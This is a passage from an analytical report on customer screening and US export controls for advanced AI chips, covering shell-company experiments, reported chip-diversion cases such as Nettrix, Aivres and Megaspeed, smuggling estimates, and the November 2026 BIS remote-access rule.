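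Agents in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the identification rules than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Agents in poorer countries were at least as compliant as those in rich ones.

Regulation is a plausible explanation. Anyone in the United States could sell shell companies without a licence, whereas Findley and colleagues found that formation agents in several countries that regulated them almost always asked for identification. Foreign governments had also pressed tax havens to reform for years. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compare the experiment with a database of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions. By 2010, many offshore centres had stricter rules on paper than most of the larger economies pressing them.

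The researchers could not randomly assign strict rules to countries, so other differences between countries may matter. A small island that earns much of its income from company formation has few agents to supervise and a good reason to protect its reputation, whereas the United States has thousands of agents and company formation is a tiny part of its economy.

The group repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with 5,400 comparable requests and a pool of more than 6,000 agents. Many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership since the first round, but the preliminary results showed no improvement and perhaps a decline. These results and the near-perfect records in some regulated countries suggest that supervising the people who do the checks may matter more than adding rules. The head of the intergovernmental body that sets the standards complained in 2021 that most banks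 and supervisors took a "tick-box approach".

Both rounds measured what agents said they would require, so some might have asked for more before forming a company. But an agent who tells a customer that no documents are necessary has at least failed to deter that customer.

### The bank experiment

Banks have more to lose than most formation agents and have been subject to KYC rules for much longer. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and used them to ask for corporate accounts at what they describe as all the world's internationally connected banks. They formed a dozen companies, according to the study's replication data.

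Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. A company's risk made little or no difference to how often banks engaged with it, offered it an account or properly identified its owner, even though banks are supposed to check riskier customers more closely.

This result is about the third step of a KYC check, assessing risk. A bank that demanded a certified passport from everyone and a bank that demanded nothing from anyone would both show no difference between risky and ordinary customers. The first would identify customers well, but neither would use what it learned to decide which customers to investigate. A bank needs to make that judgement to catch a sanctioned owner who returns with a genuine passport.

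Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines, handling each enquiry in much the same way whatever its content. A bank that knowingly accepted risk for profit should have been keener when the company offered more money, but the banks were not. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, says that banks "turn a blind eye" to risky customers, which is probably unfair as a description of their motives. If banks do follow routines, higher fines alone may do less than changing the routine, for example by requiring a second person to review certain answers.

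The bank results have similar limits to those for formation agents. A bank that replies to an e-mail has not yet opened an account, and it may do its serious checks later.

These experiments also deceive people who have not agreed to take part, and take up staff time. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) reports that a university ethics board cleared the early work on formation agents. The researchers defend the bank study on the grounds that such experiments serve the public by holding rich and powerful organisations to account. That defence applies better to large banks than to formation agents, some of whom work alone.

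### From invented firms to compute buyers

The invented firms in these tests had no predecessors. CMS's contractor had a procedure for checking suppliers' owners against government lists of people barred from federal health programmes, but an invented owner cannot be on such a list. The inspector in Maryland asked whether the owner had business partners, or relatives in the medical supply business. Those are good questions for finding a re-registered firm, but this company had no real connections to find.

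By contrast, a re-registered firm with a working business can easily show a visitor its premises and equipment, but it may share people or property with the firm it replaced.

| Check | Invented firm | Re-registered firm with a working business |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the owner's identity | Can expose a made-up person | Passes if the owner or a nominee has a genuine passport |
| Visit the premises | Can find an empty room | Finds a real business |
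| Confirm a licence with the issuer | Exposes a forgery | Passes if the regulator has already licensed the new firm |
| Compare with sanctioned firms | Has nothing to find | May find shared owners, addresses or equipment |

Iguala BusMex had coaches, drivers and an office, so it would probably have done better than GAO's companies in a site inspection. One real fraud case that GAO describes also involved a past that a screener could have looked for. A woman who had been a secretary for a fraudulent equipment supplier opened her own company in the same location with her former employer's help, and Medicare paid the new company $372,286.

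The undercover tests are therefore poor evidence of how often screening would recognise a returning offender. They are better evidence about front companies, which may also have little history and no convincing use for what they are buying. A chip seller that accepts a new trading company's description of its data centre without checking with anyone else makes the same mistake as the sellers that accepted GAO's false licences.

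Large compute contracts get more scrutiny than e-mail enquiries. A company that orders $50 million of servers will probably have to deal with the seller's credit department, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might notice something odd. A front company may find it hard to answer an engineer's questions about power and cooling, for example. This extra scrutiny is a good reason not to apply the 48% figure to chip sales.

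But these people mostly check whether the customer can pay and whether the equipment will work, and a well-funded evader could satisfy them on both. The Medicare applications also went through months of review, two site visits and two initial rejections, and nobody discovered that the companies were fake.

A large contract could make the seller less careful. Formation agents asked for less identification when the customer offered extra money, although banks did not. A salesperson whose bonus depends on a $50 million order has a reason to accept a weak explanation, unless someone else can stop the sale.

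Renting a modest amount of computing power online is much more like the e-mail experiments, because the customer may never speak to anyone at the provider and can try another provider if the first asks too many questions.

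## How sanctioned AI-chip buyers have come back

Chinese firms that cannot lawfully buy American AI chips have reportedly obtained them through new companies, affiliates and front companies. The evidence comes from government listings, indictments and newspaper investigations, and courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular companies. Since October 2022, the United States has also controlled exports of its most advanced chips to any buyer in China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. A Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List can therefore buy many ordinary American goods but needs a licence for the best AI chips. A front company in another country may be hiding either a listed customer or an unlisted one in China.

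### A new company: Nettrix

BIS put Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, on the Entity List in June 2019. The entry included several of Sugon's other names, such as Dawning and Shuguang, according to National Law Review's *US Adds Five Chinese Companies to Department of Commerce Entity List*.

Six months later, a woman who had recently been a Sugon vice president founded the server company Nettrix, Asia Times reports. Within another six months, it was a leading maker of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Nettrix formed ties with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Nettrix could lawfully buy even Nvidia's best chips for almost three years, until controls on advanced chips for all of China began in October 2022.

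The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Nettrix to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, more than five years after the company opened. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that Nettrix had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, and had provided "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon. It does not mention who founded the company. Nettrix has denied violating sanctions, according to a short summary in Semiconductor Packaging News, *Sugon spin-off helps China evade US chip bans*.

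Sugon stayed in business, so Nettrix did not replace it as Iguala BusMex replaced Angel Tours. Nettrix's founder may also have had an honest reason to leave Sugon, since it is hard to build servers at a company that has lost its suppliers. But a seller who compared her name with those of officers at sanctioned companies could have found the link to Sugon immediately and asked whether Nettrix would be working for it. Asia Times traced her back to 2014, when Sugon joined the Shanghai stock exchange and she was 19th among 321 staff eligible for share options. GAO's trucking formula would not have flagged her, because it counts an officer match only if the company names also match.

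Matching addresses would not have helped much either. Nettrix shares an address in Kunshan with Suma, another technology company, but BIS listed both on the same day, so until then a match would have connected two unlisted companies. Old ownership records linked Suma to Sugon. BIS listed Sugon in June 2019, and a month later Sugon sold its 30% stake in Suma to a firm whose legal representative had been a Sugon senior vice president.

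Newer companies have similar links. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (China's military) examined the firms that Nvidia names as partners in China. One of them, Changkuai, says it was founded in 2023. Its website uses a registration number belonging to Hygon, a chip company that BIS listed together with Sugon. All ten of Changkuai's recent patent applications name the same three inventors, and those names also appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix. Many people in China have the same name, so one match would prove little, but three together are hard to explain as a coincidence.

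None of the four companies answered The Wire China's questions. Nvidia said that joining its partner network does not mean a firm receives its products. The article does not show that Changkuai has bought restricted chips.

### Affiliates: Inspur

BIS listed Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, on 2 March 2023, but did not list six of its subsidiaries until 25 March 2025. For those two years, the legally distinct standard, which treated subsidiaries as separate from a listed parent, let the six buy American goods that Inspur Group could not buy without a licence. BIS acknowledged this gap when it listed them, according to the law firm Fredrikson. BIS also stated that the subsidiaries had bought or tried to buy American goods for Chinese government or military supercomputers.

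Any seller could have noticed the connection, because all six had "Inspur" in their names and two gave addresses on Inspur Road. Software that looks for similar names would probably have flagged them, and checking their ownership would have confirmed the link. But the sales were legal, so better detection would have helped only if the seller chose to refuse. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, to deal with cases like this.

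Inspur's California business changed its name to Aivres after the 2023 listing but kept the same offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation described in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip*. Asia Times, citing the same investigation, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

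The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, because it is an American company. Inspur's stake in Aivres's parent, about a third according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, is also below the rule's 50% threshold on its own.

The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres for roughly $100 million, after Aivres helped it find a customer, the Shanghai AI start-up INF Tech. PC Gamer reports that the servers went to China, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that they are in Jakarta and that INF Tech rents them. The second account seems more likely because Indosat bought them to serve INF Tech. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, and the deal appears to have been legal.

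Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a much larger plan for Aivres to supply about 36,000 Blackwell chips to a Malaysian site for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

The Wire China also found a newer company with links to Inspur. Xiamen Yuanchou, which trades as Rithmax, registered phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use. At least 22 of the inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary, and its marketing for four servers uses the same wording as Inspur's. Yet a corporate database traces all its ownership to government bodies and names city funds in Xiamen as its major investors, so an ownership check might never lead to Inspur. Under GAO's formula, the phone numbers would earn 1 point, below the threshold. Neither Rithmax nor Inspur responded to The Wire China.

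### Front companies

By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, servers worth $2.5 billion went to a buyer that prosecutors call Company-1, which could not have stored or used so many. Prosecutors allege that brokers moved most of the servers to China, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there, all in April and May 2025.

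If the allegations are true, a visit to Company-1 should have revealed that the data centre space did not exist. But prosecutors also allege that the defendants directed Company-1's orders. A seller's own checks offer little protection if the people responsible for the sale are working with the customer, so somebody outside the sales team would have had to make the visit.

BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. Another seller who searched for adverse news about the company in between might well have found nothing.

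A smaller case has already led to a plea deal. About 1,776 of Nvidia's H100 chips, bought through a company called Hao Global, are believed to have reached China. According to The Wire China, the company's owner, Hsu, switched to warehouses near New York after BIS agents detained a shipment in Atlanta. BIS investigators allege that workers there opened deliveries from the server maker Lenovo and relabelled the Nvidia chips with a fake company name. Relabelling happens after the sale, so the seller's best chance to stop the scheme was to find out beforehand what the buyer wanted the chips for.

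Sometimes a buyer's name is enough to raise the question of why it wants AI chips. Epoch AI's list of cases includes one involving 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and a company called Janford Realtor. The name suggests an estate agent, which would have no obvious use for that many AI chips.

Singapore has also brought charges. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not an American request. By November 2026, the case involved five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Two of those companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions over about nine months.

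The average was about 22 servers per transaction, so each purchase would have looked much more ordinary than the total. The same man was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, so a seller who grouped customers by their officers could have added up the orders. But prosecutors have charged Aperia too. Aperia's own supplier had the best reason to look, and would have needed to ask about Aperia's customers.

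Some intermediaries do little to hide whom they serve. The Wire China compared Nvidia's partner list with Chinese procurement records and found that at least 23 of more than 120 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. The records don't show what the winners delivered, and many don't mention Nvidia products. Still, a seller could run the same search on its own distributors.

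Site visits don't always work either. One broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts 2,400 chips from William's deals as diverted, excluding attempts it knows failed. Servers can be moved after an inspection, so it is a better test to check later whether the buyer still has them. Fortune reports that Nvidia later asked Super Micro and Dell to do this with customers in Southeast Asia.

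### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the most contested case. Investigators suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, but public sources do not show that it replaced a sanctioned firm. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, which is also the name of a Shenzhen gaming company, and changed its name in March 2023, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) instead described 7Road as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Whichever description is right, a screener comparing Megaspeed with sanctioned firms would probably have found no predecessor.

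Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a rewritten news-agency report, names the owner as Swiftdata, a Singapore company that opened in October 2023 and shares Megaspeed's office address. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

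A chart of shareholders also wouldn't have shown a large loan. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent the money in 2024 to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. The loan doesn't show that Alibaba controlled Speedmatrix or received any chips from it, but it would have been a good reason to ask who was going to use Speedmatrix's chips.

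The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips rests partly on a gap between the number it imported and the number Nvidia found. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China. Some could also have been in storage or in transit, and Cotton's letter repeats press reports that Megaspeed had left chips in their boxes.

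Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. In November 2026 it announced it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, but its trade ministry is still investigating.

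The official response took more than two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS and Singapore law enforcement visit the company |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List |

The June 2025 visit was an end-use check, in which officials check whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the check took place that month and that the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Officials have not published what they found.

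For the next 17 months, a seller who relied on the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed on it, even though Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, while it tried to avoid raising tensions with China. A company's absence from the list may therefore reflect diplomacy as much as the company's record.

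The six linked companies include Apex and, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Swiftdata and Speedmatrix. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will review licence applications from all seven companies under a presumption of denial.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and the listing lacks a designation that would extend restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because separate worldwide controls already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. If that is right, the listing's main effect is that BIS will probably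 refuse licence applications instead of considering them.

As of December 2026, American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating Megaspeed, and neither has announced charges against it.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

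The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that have gone missing or left lawful supply chains in known cases. Epoch AI then lowers that figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up 252,000 of the 282,000, or 89%, and no court has ruled on either.

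The adjustment for undetected smuggling is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted computing power, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases came to 100,000 chips, the true total would be a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

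The second method starts with sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal and can be advertised. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first method.

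Two earlier estimates are lower, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

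The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS would therefore affect all three.

Documented purchases are far smaller. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips named in the records and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

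Epoch AI's estimate also excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. If Indosat's servers are in Jakarta, the estimate excludes them, even though a Shanghai company can use them.

### Which checks would have flagged the known cases

Public evidence on five cases is detailed enough to roughly compare four checks. Here, a list check means an exact-match search for the buyer's name before BIS listed the buyer, an ownership check flags any stake held by a listed firm, and a site visit includes counting the chips.

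| Case | List check | Ownership check | People-and-assets match | Site visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettrix | No | No known stake | Yes | No, it was a real business |
| Inspur's six subsidiaries | No | Yes | Yes | No, they were real businesses |
| Aivres | No | Yes, a minority stake | Yes | No, it was a real business |
| Company-1 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Megaspeed | No | Unclear | No known predecessor | Yes, the count fell short |
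| Cases flagged | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An ownership check with a strict 50% test would flag at most one of the five cases, the Inspur subsidiaries, and perhaps not all six subsidiaries. A seller who used both a people-and-assets match and a site visit would have had reason to stop and ask questions in all five cases. Even then, the law would have allowed many of the sales in the Inspur and Aivres cases.

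The list check scores zero partly because of how cases become known. When a listed company orders chips in its own name and the seller refuses, there is no scandal to report, so the table leaves out the list check's successes. The score for people-and-assets matching is probably too high for a similar reason. Reporters linked Sugon to Nettrix, and Inspur to Aivres, by following people and offices. They would have had much more trouble linking a company that had changed its staff and moved.

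These cases are also no guide to how often screening would flag honest companies. Large server makers employ thousands of people, many of whom later work for such companies. A seller that refused every start-up with a former Sugon engineer would catch another company like Nettrix, but might turn away many firms with no continuing connection to Sugon. Site visits probably raise fewer false alarms, but they cost more and have to be repeated.

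If Epoch AI's central assumption is right, about three-quarters of diverted computing power has never been discovered. The people behind it may have been lucky, but some probably avoided the mistakes that exposed others, such as buying more servers than the front company could plausibly use. A screen built only from known cases would work best against the least careful evaders.

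## What the law now asks of chip sellers and data centres

Until November 2026, American export controls dealt mainly with who could buy advanced AI chips. On 19 November, a BIS interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect that also covers who can rent them. The rule already binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Chip sellers must now find out whom their data centre customers serve, and data centres outside the United States may need a licence to keep using chips they already own.

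### Earlier attempts to check compute customers

In January 2021 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. The department published a proposal three years later. It would have required providers to run a written identification programme, identify the beneficial owners and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that hackers could use.

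The department appears never to have issued a final rule. The part about AI training came from a second executive order, issued in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

BIS then issued guidance in May 2025 that gave chip exporters a list of red flags, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the servers it is ordering. National Law Review notes that the guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. A seller can still go ahead with a flagged sale, but has to resolve the red flag first.

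In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling chips to buyers in China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for these chips, but now considers each application on its merits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply for American buyers and that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". BIS was therefore already making sellers vouch for how their customers operate, but only for sales that needed one of these licences.

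### The threshold of 12 million

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A covered company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of these countries. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

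TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the line with its 758th H100. (With a slightly lower TPP of 15,824, it would be the 759th.) National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

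| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low. A cluster of 758 H100s fits into 95 servers, which together draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the figure in the May 2025 guidance. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Because the new threshold is fixed in TPP, fewer chips will fit under it as chips get faster.

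TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to depend on how much hardware a customer can use at once, not on how long they use it. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s for a year (182,500 chip-days) stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend (2,000 chip-days) crosses it.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and resources as one system. But a customer can still spread its orders over unconnected operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three operators, it has 2,100 chips, and no operator has exceeded 12 million TPP. Running one large training job across all three would be slow and awkward, but many smaller jobs would be easy to divide.

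Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that BIS has not clearly settled whether to add together the access of several covered companies using the same data centre. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would have about 4.7 million TPP apiece and 14.2 million between them, so whether the data centre needs a licence could depend on whether BIS combines their access.

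### A second test, which BIS says is not new

Since October 2023, a separate section, 744.23, has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a covered country. Many companies took the phrase to mean the buyer or recipient. BIS now says the phrase also includes, and always has included, a company headquartered in a covered country that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

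The two tests cover different data centres. Here are four invented ones, each with a single Chinese customer:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | TPP the customer can use | Over 12 million? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 4.7 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |

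A small data centre with one big Chinese tenant may therefore have been a problem for its chip supplier since 2023, even though the new threshold would not affect the data centre. Before BIS announced the rule, Nvidia had set a similar limit, saying it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*.

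### What the seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and in export law a seller who is aware of a high probability counts as knowing. That would normally reward a seller for asking few questions. BIS dealt with this in a note to section 744.24, which works roughly as follows:

1. The seller asks the data centre how it checks its own customers, and keeps enough information to show BIS.
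2. Those checks have to cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, that is a red flag. BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead.
4. A seller who ships without a licence must tell the data centre that it will need one if it later starts to serve covered companies above the threshold.

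The fourth step matters because the data centre's duties continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which can need a licence even though the chips have not moved. According to WilmerHale, the duty falls on whoever has the chips, including an operator who had no part in importing them. If the supplier learns that a data centre has begun serving a covered company on this scale, it may also have to notify BIS, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

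Sellers may also have to check who their customers' customers are. In its introduction to the rule, BIS includes data centres whose customer is not a covered company but trains AI models for one, helps to train them or provides models to one. (BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule.) Read literally, this includes a Norwegian data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch start-up, if the start-up sells its chatbot to a Swedish manufacturer with a Chinese parent. BIS may not intend to pursue cases like this, but the data centre would have to ask the start-up who its customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

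The presumption of knowledge is probably the most useful part of the rule for catching evaders, because it penalises ignorance. It works against a data centre that keeps no records, but false records can defeat it because the seller relies on a description of checks it did not carry out, supplied by a data centre that wants more chips. Most of the sellers in GAO's undercover tests accepted a false licence. BIS expects "sufficient" information, so a bare assurance should not be enough, but a dishonest operator can supply extensive false documentation.

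Under the one exclusion, nobody needs a section 744.24 licence for computing power that a covered company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks videos or products for each user, as long as the seller reports it to BIS. Systems that include generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). But chips used to rank videos can quickly be switched to training a chatbot, and a company like ByteDance does both, so a report filed at the time of sale is weak evidence of how the chips are used a year later.

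### The February deadline

Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the licence must be granted by then, so an operator that applies promptly can still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. More fundamentally, WilmerHale point out that BIS did not identify the prohibition these licences would lift.

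Indosat is one company likely to need a licence. If its roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips are B200s, their aggregate TPP is about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. In that case, Indosat now needs a licence to keep serving its Shanghai customer, INF Tech, if INF Tech can use all the chips.

An operator that continues after missing the deadline faces "future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that wants to buy next year's chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

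BIS will consider these applications case by case, but according to A&O Shearman, it presumes that it will refuse a Chinese company's application to buy the most advanced chips. On paper, BIS is therefore more open to a Chinese company renting a Blackwell chip than buying one. This may be sensible, since BIS can attach conditions to the licence.

### Five countries, and what other governments ask

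The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Chips for the United Arab Emirates come under a separate rule from July 2026.

A supplier does not need one of these licences if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. It must instead send BIS a monthly report that lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS should see most lawful shipments to the five countries in a licence application or a report. That would help it notice a buyer who splits a large order, as Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly did.

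The American exclusion depends on where the recipient is headquartered. Aivres, Inspur's renamed California business, would now need a licence to sell to Indosat, because Indosat is Indonesian. But if the people behind a sanctioned firm formed an American company through a nominee and had it open a data centre in Malaysia, that company would qualify for the exclusion on paper. Companies formed in the United States no longer have to tell FinCEN who owns them, so the supplier might struggle to identify the real parent for its monthly report. The other controls on sales to Chinese-owned companies would still apply, but they also depend on the supplier finding the owner.

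The licence requirement in section 744.24 does not apply to data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this section, though sanctions law would still apply. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify its customer, but it appears to have stalled. As a result, a data centre operator in Johor may have to ask more about a Chinese tenant than one in Virginia does.

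Other governments do less to make data centres check their tenants. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, not on those that rent out chips. Singapore's authorities have pursued false statements about where servers were going, but penalties for such statements help only when a supplier has asked about the destination. In the Megaspeed case, the authorities investigated "potential false declarations", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

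Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would show whether a data centre has the chips it bought and is running them, but not who is using them.

Foreign governments have a reason to go further, because BIS says it will seek additional consequences for countries and companies that evade the rule, including import restrictions and, for some, addition to the Entity List.

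### Nobody has to ask about predecessors

Under the November rule, a data centre has to find out where a customer is headquartered and who owns and controls it. The law firms that describe these checks do not mention asking whether the customer continues the business of a sanctioned firm or has managers who used to run one. BIS comes closest in its introduction, where it says the ownership checks should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

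This matters much less for companies in China, because the controls on advanced chips now apply to every company headquartered there. Nettrix could once buy chips that Sugon could not, because BIS had restricted Sugon by name. A country-wide restriction is crude, but a company cannot escape it by re-registering in the same country.

The gap opens when the new firm is somewhere else:

| Renter of more than 12 million TPP | Is it a covered company? | Would the required checks show a problem? |
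|---|---|---|
| A new Chinese company founded by managers of a listed one | Yes | Yes |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group | Yes | Yes |
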